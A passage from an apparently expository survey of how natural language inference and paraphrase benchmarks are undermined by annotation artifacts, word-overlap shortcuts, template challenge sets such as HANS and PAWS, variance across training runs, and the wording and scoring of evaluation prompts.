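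To test this, they trained RoBERTa on SNLI and chose test items that a hypothesis-only model, or a simple word-counting model, had labelled correctly. They then rewrote each premise to make a different label correct, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. In one item, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which makes the same hypothesis an entailment. There were 50 items for each change of label.

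| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

RoBERTa scores 73% on average. A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answers and get nearly all of these examples wrong, and a word-counting model that saw both sentences scored 16%, so RoBERTa must be using the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong baseline should be treated as a warning that models may be ignoring the premise, not as proof that they are.

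Their title is too strong, though. RoBERTa scored 91% on the original SNLI test set, so it lost about 18 points on the edited items. Doubtful labels may account for some of this drop. The second annotator's chance-corrected agreement with the new labels was 0.78, or about 85% raw agreement if the three labels were equally common. The 42% is harder to explain this way, even with a margin of error of 14 points. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI typically add a detail that the premise lacks, and RoBERTa seems to have kept treating such details as a sign of "neutral" even when the new premise confirmed them.

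Elazar and colleagues replaced the hand-written premises with a method that works at any scale. They take an item that a model has labelled entailment or contradiction and swap in the premise of another item chosen at random. The new premise and the hypothesis are almost certainly unrelated, so the model should change its answer to "neutral". They use the share of answers that change to measure how much a model relies on the premise.

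On MNLI, the share of answers that changed ranged from 47% to 82% across twelve trained models. The model with the lowest share had hardly learned the task, with an accuracy of 61%, but even BERT and RoBERTa kept their old answer for at least a quarter of the swapped pairs. On two other NLI datasets, RTE and WANLI, nearly all answers changed. Hypothesis-only models also did much worse on these two datasets than on MNLI, scoring at most about 10 points higher than always guessing the most common label.

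A strong partial-input baseline doesn't always mean that models ignore the rest of the input, however. In QQP, one question alone reveals a good deal about the label, but the models still changed their answer for at least 97% of the swapped pairs. The obvious reason is that two random questions share few words, so a model that judged duplicates by word overlap would pass the test easily. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also had to leave out SNLI because only 70% of the swapped pairs they checked were really neutral. SNLI treats both sentences as describing the same scene, so many pairs of unrelated captions count as contradictions.

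Further training can stop a model from ignoring unrelated premises without affecting its score. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs with the label "neutral" to T5's training data, the share of changed answers on MNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy stayed at 89.3%. So T5's score had not depended on ignoring unrelated premises. However, T5 may have learned only to answer "neutral" whenever the two sentences were about different things.

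GPT-3, an early large language model that the researchers prompted instead of training, moved in the opposite direction. With no examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 53.7% and it changed its answer for 92.9% of the swapped MNLI pairs. With nine examples, its accuracy rose to 77.4%, but it changed its answer for only 62.0% of the pairs, a drop that accuracy alone would not reveal. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised part of MNLI, but it could also have picked up cues from the examples.

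In late 2025, Ignatev and colleagues tried a third kind of premise, replacing every premise in their SNLI samples with "Something is happening." Little follows from this sentence, so a model that still finds the original label must be getting it from the hypothesis. RoBERTa found it for 51.4% of the easy items and 28.1% of the hard ones, a gap of 23.3 points. The gap was smaller, at 12.2 and 8.5 points, for two systems that turn the premise into a picture and compare the hypothesis with the picture.

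The researchers take the gap as an accurate measure of how often a model decides from the hypothesis alone. This has two problems. The first is that the best answer to almost every altered item is "neutral", and the two samples have different shares of neutral items. The published percentages imply that 88 of the 276 easy items and 70 of the 285 hard items are neutral. An unbiased model that sensibly answered "neutral" every time would therefore score 31.9% and 24.6%, a gap of 7.3 points. One of the picture-based systems has a gap of 8.5 points, which is only slightly larger.

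The second problem is that a model's behaviour with an empty premise may not predict its behaviour with a real one. With an empty premise, RoBERTa got 51.4% of the easy items right, well above what guessing or a constant answer would give, so it does use cues in the hypothesis when it has nothing else. But with the real premises it got 83.1% of the hard items right, even though the cues in those items suggest the wrong answer.

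### Hypotheses written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models instead of crowd workers to write test items. To test whether this removes the workers' habits, Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models (GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, with small changes to the output format. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises and for a full evaluation set. The researchers then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone.

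An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), gives the accuracy for every combination of training and test set.

| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
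| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The label is much easier to predict from the hypothesis alone when any of the three models wrote it than when a worker did, and it is easiest with GPT-4. Mislabelling doesn't explain this, since Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. GPT-4's hypotheses were correct but repetitive. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of them, and it reliably contradicts a photo caption because few of the people in the photos are swimming.

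Some of the repetition may come from the writing prompt. "There" is a telltale word for GPT-4's entailments, and "sitting" and "couch" are telltale words for Mistral's contradictions. All three words appear in the example the models were shown. Language models are known to copy from their prompts, so this explanation is more convincing for the models than it was for the crowd workers, but Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt and couldn't test it.

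The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models. Many people with different habits wrote SNLI, while a single model generated each of the new datasets. A worker could remember the previous caption and try something new, as SNLI's help page advised, but the models generated each set of hypotheses with no record of the others. Newer models with better instructions might do better. Even so, having a person check each label, as many developers do, would not have caught the problem, because nearly all of GPT-4's items are fine when read individually.

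A classifier that learned cues from hypotheses written by SNLI's workers scored 72% on their hypotheses but 88% on GPT-4's (top right of the table). If a developer tests an SNLI-trained model on new items written by GPT-4, the model could therefore score higher by relying on the same cues, and the developer could mistake that score for evidence that the model's ability carries over to new data.

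## Test sets built from templates and word swaps

A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect a surface cue that depends on both sentences, such as word overlap. To test whether a model relies on such a cue, researchers build a challenge set, in which the cue points to the wrong answer. They need these items because a model that relies on the cue and one that uses the sentences' meaning mostly give the same answers on ordinary items.

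Word overlap is a reliable cue for entailment in MNLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The label is entailment for 2,158 of them and something else for 261, so always answering "entailment" for such pairs would be right 89% of the time. About half of the exceptions (133) have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a second rule about negation. That leaves 128 of the 392,702 training pairs from which a model could learn that shared words don't guarantee entailment.

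### Three rules that HANS tests

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three rules a model might learn from MNLI. In the table, each rule after the first is a special case of the one above it, and each of the three wrongly gives "entailment" for its example.

| Rule | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Premise | Hypothesis |
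|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

A script generated the 30,000 items in HANS from 30 templates, with 1,000 items per template. The template for the subsequence item has the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" and the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. For each rule, five templates produce items on which the rule fails and five produce items on which it works. One item on which the rule works pairs the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor advised the lawyer". Without such items, a model could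 get full marks by never answering "entailment".

The HANS researchers chose words so that every noun was a plausible subject or object for the verbs. This rules out hypotheses like "The book read the student", which a model could reject without the premise. They used a verb in a construction only if it appears that way at least 50 times in MNLI's training data. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a hypothesis that didn't follow from the premise was neutral or a contradiction.

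McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested four models trained on MNLI. DAM ignores word order, and SPINN builds its representation of a sentence along a grammatical tree. Every model scored between 93% and 100% on items where the rules work. The table shows accuracy on items where the rules fail, with chance at 50%.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
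| DAM | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The two halves of HANS make it possible to separate a model's knowledge from its tendency to answer "entailment". Suppose it works out the answer for a share $k$ of the items, and answers "entailment" on the rest with probability $e$, whatever the correct label. Its accuracy where the rule works, $a_w$, and where it fails, $a_f$, will be

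$$a_w = k + (1-k)e \qquad a_f = k + (1-k)(1-e)$$

Adding the two gives $a_w + a_f = 1 + k$, so $k = a_w + a_f - 1$. BERT scored 95% and 16% on the lexical overlap items, so $k$ is 11%. It is 3% for the subsequence items and 14% for the constituent items. Under this simple model, BERT worked out very few of the answers.

HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded the 105 of 200 who failed simple control items. Three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), which makes their $k$ 52%. By contrast, nearly all the models' errors go in the direction the three rules predict.

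BERT's accuracy also varied a lot between templates. It was 39% on items that split up a conjunction ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists"), but 0% on items that swap subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist" paired with "The artist mentioned the senators").

BERT may still be able to tell a subject from an object, but the MNLI training data rarely required it to. When the researchers added 30,000 new items from the same templates to the training data, BERT scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed (84.4% against 84.1%).

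### Swapped words in PAWS

Besides its sampling bias, QQP can also teach models to rely on word overlap. It has about 1,000 pairs in which both questions contain exactly the same words, and 80% are duplicates. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) therefore built *PAWS*, a challenge set of pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

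Their program tags each word in a real question as a part of speech or as the name of a person, place or organisation. It then refills the sequence of tags with the question's own words in a different order, so a place name can only replace another place name. A language model scores the results, and the program keeps the best one if it is nearly as probable as the original. About 3% of the candidates passed these checks. People then corrected the grammar, five raters judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four raters agreed.

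The QQP version of PAWS has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are duplicates. A larger version uses sentences from Wikipedia, with extra paraphrases made by translating sentences into German and back. The table gives accuracy on QQP and on the QQP version of PAWS. Like CBOW, the bag-of-words model largely ignores word order.

| Model | QQP | PAWS, after training on QQP | PAWS, after training on QQP and PAWS |
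|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| ESIM | 85.3 | 38.9 | 66.5 |
| DIIN | 89.2 | 32.8 | 83.8 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

If the 677 test pairs have the same mix of labels as the whole set, always answering "duplicate" would score about 31%, and always answering "not duplicate" would score about 69%. BERT's 33.5% is therefore roughly what a model would score if it called almost every pair a duplicate. Its 85.0% after further training is only about 16 points better than always answering "not duplicate", and ESIM's 66.5% is no better than that.

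Still, BERT did learn to tell duplicates from other pairs. Zhang, Baldridge and He also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks duplicates above the rest. A random ranking would score about 31. BERT scored 35.1 before training on PAWS and 83.1 after.

Both versions of BERT scored 90.5% on QQP, even though one of them could hardly tell a duplicate from a question with the same words in a different order.

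### Stress tests for overlap, negation and length

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) first read 100 errors that one of the best models of 2017 made on matched MNLI items. They attributed 29% to word overlap, 13% to negation and 3% to a premise much longer than its hypothesis. They then added a statement that is always true to every item in the MNLI development set. This shouldn't change the label, because "p and something always true" is true exactly when p is.

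| Test | Change to each item |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis |
| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times |

These tests differ from HANS because the words they add weaken the link between a cue and the label, without always pointing to the wrong label. Despite its name, the word overlap test reduces overlap. The table gives accuracy on matched items for two entries in the 2017 competition and two simpler models.

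| Model | Ordinary items | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model in the competition | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| Best entry overall | 73.7 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 |
| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| CBOW | 63.5 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

The added phrases are odd, but they don't seem to confuse people much. Annotators agreed with the official labels 91% of the time on the word overlap test and 85% on the length test, similar to their agreement on ordinary MNLI items.

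On the negation test, models scored lower and gave more wrong "neutral" answers, as they did on the other two tests. Such answers made up 38.5% of the BiLSTM's errors on ordinary items and 83.2% on the word overlap test. Naik and colleagues found no increase in wrong "contradiction" answers, which would be expected if the models treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. The researchers suggest that reducing word overlap affected the models more than adding a negation did. If so, a low score on the negation test is poor evidence that a model has trouble with negation.

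The length test has a similar problem. It adds 20 words to premises that average 22, so it nearly doubles their length. The share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise stays about the same, but Jaccard similarity falls, and the premise ends in an odd repeated phrase. Any of these changes could explain a lower score. ESIM, which did well on MNLI's long pairs, lost only 2.5 points on this test.

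### BERT runs with different random seeds

The HANS results for BERT came from a single trained model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
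| HANS, lexical overlap fails | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, subsequence fails | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent fails | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Swapped subject and object only | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Passives only | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The last two rows are single templates from the lexical overlap group. Each template has 1,000 items, so a range from 0% to 66% can't be due to chance in which items were chosen. BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects in the original study came from one run, and another run could have scored far higher. The subsequence result is more dependable because all 100 runs did badly.

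On MNLI itself, the runs behaved similarly, with two runs giving the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items, and all 100 were wrong on 526. This is probably because MNLI has so few items on which the overlap rule fails. If such items are as rare in the development set as in the training data, there are only six or seven. A model that got all of them right would score less than 0.1 points higher than one that got them all wrong.

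Small differences between runs on an ordinary test set may also mean very little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained a BERT model of the same size 1,000 times on a collection of news paraphrases. The runs in the top 15% on the validation set scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. The run with the best ordinary score is therefore unlikely to be one that also does well on HANS.

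Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether the runs fall into distinct groups. They used the same 100 MNLI runs and trained 100 more models on QQP and 48 on CoLA. To compare two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they mixed the weights in varying proportions $\alpha$ and measured the loss $L$, a measure of error, of each mixture. The height of the barrier between the two models is

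$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1}\left[L(\alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\right]$$

When the barrier is low, mixtures of the two models work about as well as the models themselves, while a high barrier means that training probably led to different solutions. The researchers used only ordinary validation data to group the runs by the highest barrier anywhere on the line between each pair, then compared the groups on other tests.

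| Task and measure | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| HANS, lexical overlap fails, accuracy | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP, F1 | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| PAWS, F1 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| CoLA in-domain, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA out-of-domain, Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The evidence for distinct groups is strongest on MNLI. The 12 runs in the smaller group behave as if they ignored word order. The larger group is more sensitive to grammar but tends to do worse on HANS items where the constituent rule fails. A run that avoids one shortcut can therefore be more prone to another. Since these are McCoy, Min and Linzen's own runs, the result helps explain the variation they found but doesn't independently confirm it.

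The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. The QQP groups differ by only 1.2 points on PAWS. They differ more on QQP itself, relative to the spread within the larger group, and Juneja and colleagues accept that PAWS may not capture what separates them. On CoLA, the smaller group is a single run out of 48. The researchers also trained RoBERTa on MNLI, and those runs did better on HANS and formed no clear groups.

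A model that scores 84% on MNLI may get two thirds of the subject–object swaps right or none of them. The score also can't show which of two training methods produces models that handle word order better. To make that comparison, researchers need challenge-set results from several runs of each method.

### Old scores and current language models

These results are mostly from 2018 to 2022 and describe models trained on MNLI or QQP. BERT still scores poorly on HANS after ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) reports average scores over three runs of 9.5% where the lexical overlap rule fails, 1.4% where the subsequence rule fails and 5.3% where the constituent rule fails. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses HANS to look for the same rules in Llama 2 7B, a larger language model that the researchers also trained on MNLI.

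A chat model that answers from a prompt, without special training on MNLI, is less likely to follow these rules, but its MNLI score can't show whether it does. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) gives MNLI accuracies of 81.5% for GPT-4o, 80.7% for Mistral Large 3 and 74.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All three are lower than BERT's score of about 84%, but a BERT run with that score may fail every subject–object swap. The chat models could easily do better than BERT on HANS despite their lower MNLI scores, and only testing them on HANS would show whether they do.

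### The case against templates

HANS has 30,000 items but only 30 templates, which share a small vocabulary of words such as "doctor", "actor" and "senator". Its scores depend heavily on which constructions the researchers chose. BERT's 16% on the lexical overlap items is the average of its scores on five templates, which ranged from 0% to 39%, so five other templates could have given a very different figure. The negation stress test is even narrower, since it adds the same five words to every item.

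Templates can also introduce cues of their own. Naik and colleagues made a further test of numerical reasoning, with premises such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags". Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, found that three rules, none of which involves any arithmetic, correctly label 82% of its 7,596 items:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" (1,235 right, none wrong).
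2. If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer "neutral" (2,532 right, 132 wrong).
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment" (2,466 right, 1,231 wrong).

A third objection is that models can master some of these tests after very little extra training. Liu, Schwartz and Smith further trained MNLI-trained models on up to 1,000 items from a stress test. They call this inoculation because it exposes the model to a small dose of the problem. They interpret the possible outcomes as follows.

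| Outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model now does well on both test sets | The original training data lacked examples of this kind |
| Neither score changes much | The model has a weakness that examples don't easily fix |
| The score on the original test set falls | The two datasets conflict, for instance because they have different artifacts |

After further training on 100 examples, ESIM recovered more than 90% of what it had lost on the word overlap and negation tests, and kept its MNLI score. On the numerical test, it recovered the full loss with 100 examples, but its MNLI score fell substantially, which fits the finding that a few crude rules solve that test. Further training hardly helped with length mismatch, but this is weak evidence of a lasting weakness because ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on that test.

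A quick recovery is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. A model could pass the negation test by learning to ignore the phrase "and false is not true", and this wouldn't harm its MNLI score because the phrase never occurs there. Naik and colleagues had already retrained a BiLSTM on MNLI together with a copy of the data that included the phrase. It then scored 68.9% on the negation test, but 49.0% when the test used "green is not red" instead, so it had learned to handle one phrase and not irrelevant additions in general.

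McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen ran a similar check on HANS. They added items from most of the templates to BERT's training data and tested BERT on the templates they had withheld. The table shows some of those scores.

| Withheld template | Trained on MNLI only | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object, not entailed | 0 | 100 |
| Relative clause on the subject, not entailed | 1 | 93 |
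| Conjunction, not entailed | 39 | 8 |
| Passive, not entailed | 0 | 0 |
| Passive, entailed | 100 | 0 |

BERT learned something general about subjects and objects, since it had seen no examples of the simple swap. It did poorly on the passives, however. When the researchers withheld the entailed passives, the training data still contained non-entailed ones, and BERT apparently learned a new shortcut from the templates, treating a passive premise as a sign of "not entailed".

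The extra training also helped only partly outside HANS. On a separate test set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, training with all the HANS templates raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed items from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

These are good reasons not to treat a high score on a template test as evidence of understanding, but much weaker reasons to dismiss a low score. If someone claims that a model with 84% on MNLI understands which sentences follow from which, the model should label "The senators mentioned the artist" as not entailing "The artist mentioned the senators". If it gets this wrong in 1,000 variations, the claim is false, however few other constructions the test covers. The claim is still false if a little training would fix the problem, because it was about the model before that training.

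A low score is convincing only if competent readers find the items clear, and it is evidence of a particular shortcut only if the errors are the ones that shortcut would produce. HANS meets both conditions fairly well, since linguists scored 97% and the models' errors were one-sided. The negation test shows that models are easily distracted, but the pattern of errors doesn't support the explanation the test was built to check. Both results apply to models trained on particular data. BERT's perfect scores after retraining are strong evidence against the broader claim that models of its kind can't learn these distinctions.

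### Metaphors, word overlap and sentence length

Word swaps can make a test easier as well as harder. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, tested seven language models on NLI items with metaphors. In one item, the premise "Her mind is a steel trap" entails that she remembers everything. They class four of their five datasets as built by word substitution, where a writer or program typically replaces a metaphor with a literal phrase or an opposite. In many of these items, the premise and hypothesis share most of their words. The fifth dataset, Meta4XNLI, takes items with metaphors from general NLI datasets.

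They also had another language model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal language. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 72B, the best model on average, with a prompt that explained the task step by step. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the premise into the hypothesis, so a higher number means less overlap. Length is the average number of tokens per sentence. Each pair of figures gives the original version first, then the literal version.

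| Dataset | Word substitution? | Accuracy | Edit distance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | Yes | 95.4 / 88.6 | 6 / 24 | 7.3 / 8.1 |
| IMPLI | Yes | 95.0 / 87.6 | 12 / 35 | 9.1 / 9.7 |
| Meta4XNLI | No | 90.5 / 88.6 | 101 / 108 | 16.0 / 16.7 |
| FLUTE | Yes | 87.5 / 86.7 | 24 / 37 | 8.7 / 9.9 |
| Fig-QA | Yes | 85.2 / 80.6 | 27 / 36 | 7.0 / 7.6 |

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and sentence length influence the models more than metaphor does, and that word substitution may explain high scores. The comparison between datasets provides only weak, correlational evidence. Two of the substitution datasets were easier than Meta4XNLI, but the other two were harder. The paper gives no correlation coefficients, but those calculated from the five original datasets are about −0.25 between accuracy and edit distance and close to zero between accuracy and length. Among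 the four substitution datasets, accuracy falls steadily as edit distance rises, but these datasets also differ in subject matter and in how people wrote and labelled them.

Comparing the original and literal versions is better controlled, because both use the same underlying items, official labels, model and prompt. Qwen's accuracy fell on all five datasets, most of all on IMPLI and Figurative-NLI, where edit distance rose most. Length is unlikely to be the cause, because it increased by only about one token, and FLUTE had the largest increase but the smallest fall in accuracy.

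This still doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, because the rewriting not only reduced overlap but also removed metaphors and sometimes changed the meaning. In one original example, the premise and hypothesis both describe a woman as Chanel's muse. Command R+ changed the premise to say that she worked as a model, which doesn't make her a muse. Qwen correctly answered that the hypothesis no longer followed, but this counted as an error because the official label was still "entailment". The four smallest models also scored 1.5 to 7.3 points higher on the literal version of Fig-QA, even though it has less overlap.

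The results suggest that metaphor was not the main difficulty for the larger models, since replacing it with literal language didn't help them. To show that overlap caused their scores, researchers would need to vary the overlap while keeping the metaphor, and have people check that each label was still correct.

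## How the wording of the evaluation prompt changes scores

Unlike BERT, a chat model has to infer the task from the evaluation prompt, and a poor prompt can lower its score even if it could have labelled the items correctly. The tester has to choose the wording of the question, the label words, their order and the number of solved examples. The tester also has to decide whether to read the answer from the probability the model gives each label or from the text it writes.

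### One item in two prompts

One MNLI item, officially labeled contradiction, has the premise "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis "This is how things are and there are no apologies about it". The table shows this item in two prompts. The first is the layout that Madaan and colleagues used for MNLI in *Lost in Inference*. The second is one of 15 that Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) tried on ANLI in *Mind the instructions*.

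| Part | Letter prompt | Question prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Premise: Sorry but that's how it is. | Given that Sorry but that's how it is. |
| Middle | Hypothesis: This is how things are and there are no apologies about it. | Does it follow that This is how things are and there are no apologies about it. |
| Choices | A. Entailment B. Neutral C. Contradiction | Yes, no, or maybe? |
| End | Answer: | ANSWER: |

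The letter prompt contains no question, so the model has to infer the task from the layout. The question prompt uses everyday words and puts the labels in a different order, since "no" stands for contradiction and "maybe" for neutral. It also puts the premise in a sentence beginning "Given that", which suits written prose but not this remark. Since full sentences are less common in MNLI's telephone talk than in its travel guides, a prompt like this might lower a model's score more on telephone talk. A tester who used only this prompt could mistake the drop for an effect of genre.

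### Instructions that don't describe the task

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether models use the instruction in a prompt. They wrote more than 30 prompts for RTE, an older NLI dataset with two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Some prompts asked a suitable question, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the hypothesis. Others asked a misleading question ("is this a sports news?"), put an irrelevant sentence about fish stock between the premise and hypothesis, or added no words. In most of the tests, they trained the model on 4 to 256 items formatted with one of these prompts. GPT-3 instead saw 16 solved examples in the prompt.

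The models learned as quickly with irrelevant prompts as with suitable ones, though most did worse when the prompt added no words. The researchers also tested T0++ without giving it any examples. This model had been trained to follow instructions for many tasks, but not for NLI. It scored 78% both when the prompt asked whether the hypothesis was justified and when it asked whether the text was grammatical. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered the second question would have said "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. On average, T0++ still did better with suitable prompts than with any other kind.

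Webson and Pavlick took these results as a sign that models don't use instructions the way people do. They found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72%, as T0++ did, when the prompt added only a remark about Middle English inflections.

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave such prompts to people. With the remark about Middle English, people scored 79%, GPT-4 75% and T0++ 83%. People who see two sentences and a choice of "yes" or "no" apparently tend to judge whether one follows from the other. The result shows that people, like models, can succeed with an irrelevant prompt, but the 79% isn't comparable with the earlier 72% because the researchers had chosen easy items.

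People and most models responded differently to misleading prompts. The researchers tested these prompts on items where the correct answer to the misleading question was the opposite of the NLI answer. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, so they scored 0% on NLI. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, and two other models scored 60%, but each figure comes from only five items. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, though this varied widely between prompts.

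A model can look robust to changes in wording because it answers the usual NLI question even when the prompt contains a different one. For example, if a tester changes the question from "must this be true?" to "is this probably true?", the score may stay the same only because the model is still answering the first question.

### Label words, layout and instructions

In Webson and Pavlick's tests, the label words had a larger effect than the instruction. After training on 32 examples, ALBERT, a relative of BERT, had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant entailment and "no" meant non-entailment than when the labels were swapped. One version of T0 learned faster from a prompt that asked whether the paragraph started with "the", with "yes" and "no" as labels, than from a question about entailment with "cat" and "dog" as labels. Even "agree" and "disagree" worked worse than "yes"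 and "no". These results are a reason to be cautious about using "entailment" as a label, since the word is rare outside linguistics and logic.

Changing a prompt's formatting can also change scores, even when the wording stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only formatting, such as capital letters in headings, the separator after a heading and the numbering style. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with up to 1,000 items each, and kept the instruction and solved examples fixed. Among ten randomly chosen formats, the median gap between a model's best and worst accuracy was 7.5 points. The largest gap was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B on one task.

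Formatting also changed which model scored higher. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in another format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Giving every model the same prompt therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the prompt may suit one model better than another.

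Weber and colleagues studied how such choices combine. They tested Llama models of four sizes, and versions tuned to follow instructions, on 600 ANLI items in 1,536 set-ups. The large models' accuracy ranged from below chance to 67%. The instruction attached to the test item had the largest effect, partly because the researchers had already tried 15 instructions and kept only the two best and the two worst for this comparison.

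One of the two worst instructions follows the writing prompt given to MNLI's crowd workers, and asks whether the hypothesis is "definitely correct, incorrect, or inconclusive". So a prompt that faithfully describes how people made the labels may not be the best one for a model. Instructions with similar accuracy could also lead to quite different answers on individual items.

### How the tester reads the answer

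Newer studies suggest that some prompt sensitivity comes from how replies are scored. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five models multiple-choice science questions and scored the first character of each reply. The models averaged 79.6% over four ordinary prompts but 14.2% with a prompt that asked them to think step by step, because their replies then began with words such as "Let" or "First" instead of the answer letter. When the researchers searched the same replies for phrases such as "Answer: B", the average rose to 75.5%.

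They also tested ten small instruction-tuned models on 500 MNLI items with four prompts: a plain request, one that put the instruction first, one with three solved examples and one with no explicit instruction. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap on MNLI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 3.0 |
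| Llama 3.2 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.6 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.0 | 25.4 |
| Mistral | 7.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 7.0 | 53.8 |

If anything, larger models varied more than smaller ones, but with ten models this could easily be chance. A small gap isn't always a good sign, since a model that gave every item the same label would have a gap of zero. The gaps also combine the effects of changing the wording and adding examples.

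DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, at 53.8 points. It is the only one of the ten models trained to reason at length before answering, but the researchers limited each model's output to 32 tokens. It may often have run out of tokens before reaching an answer, in which case much of the gap comes from that limit.

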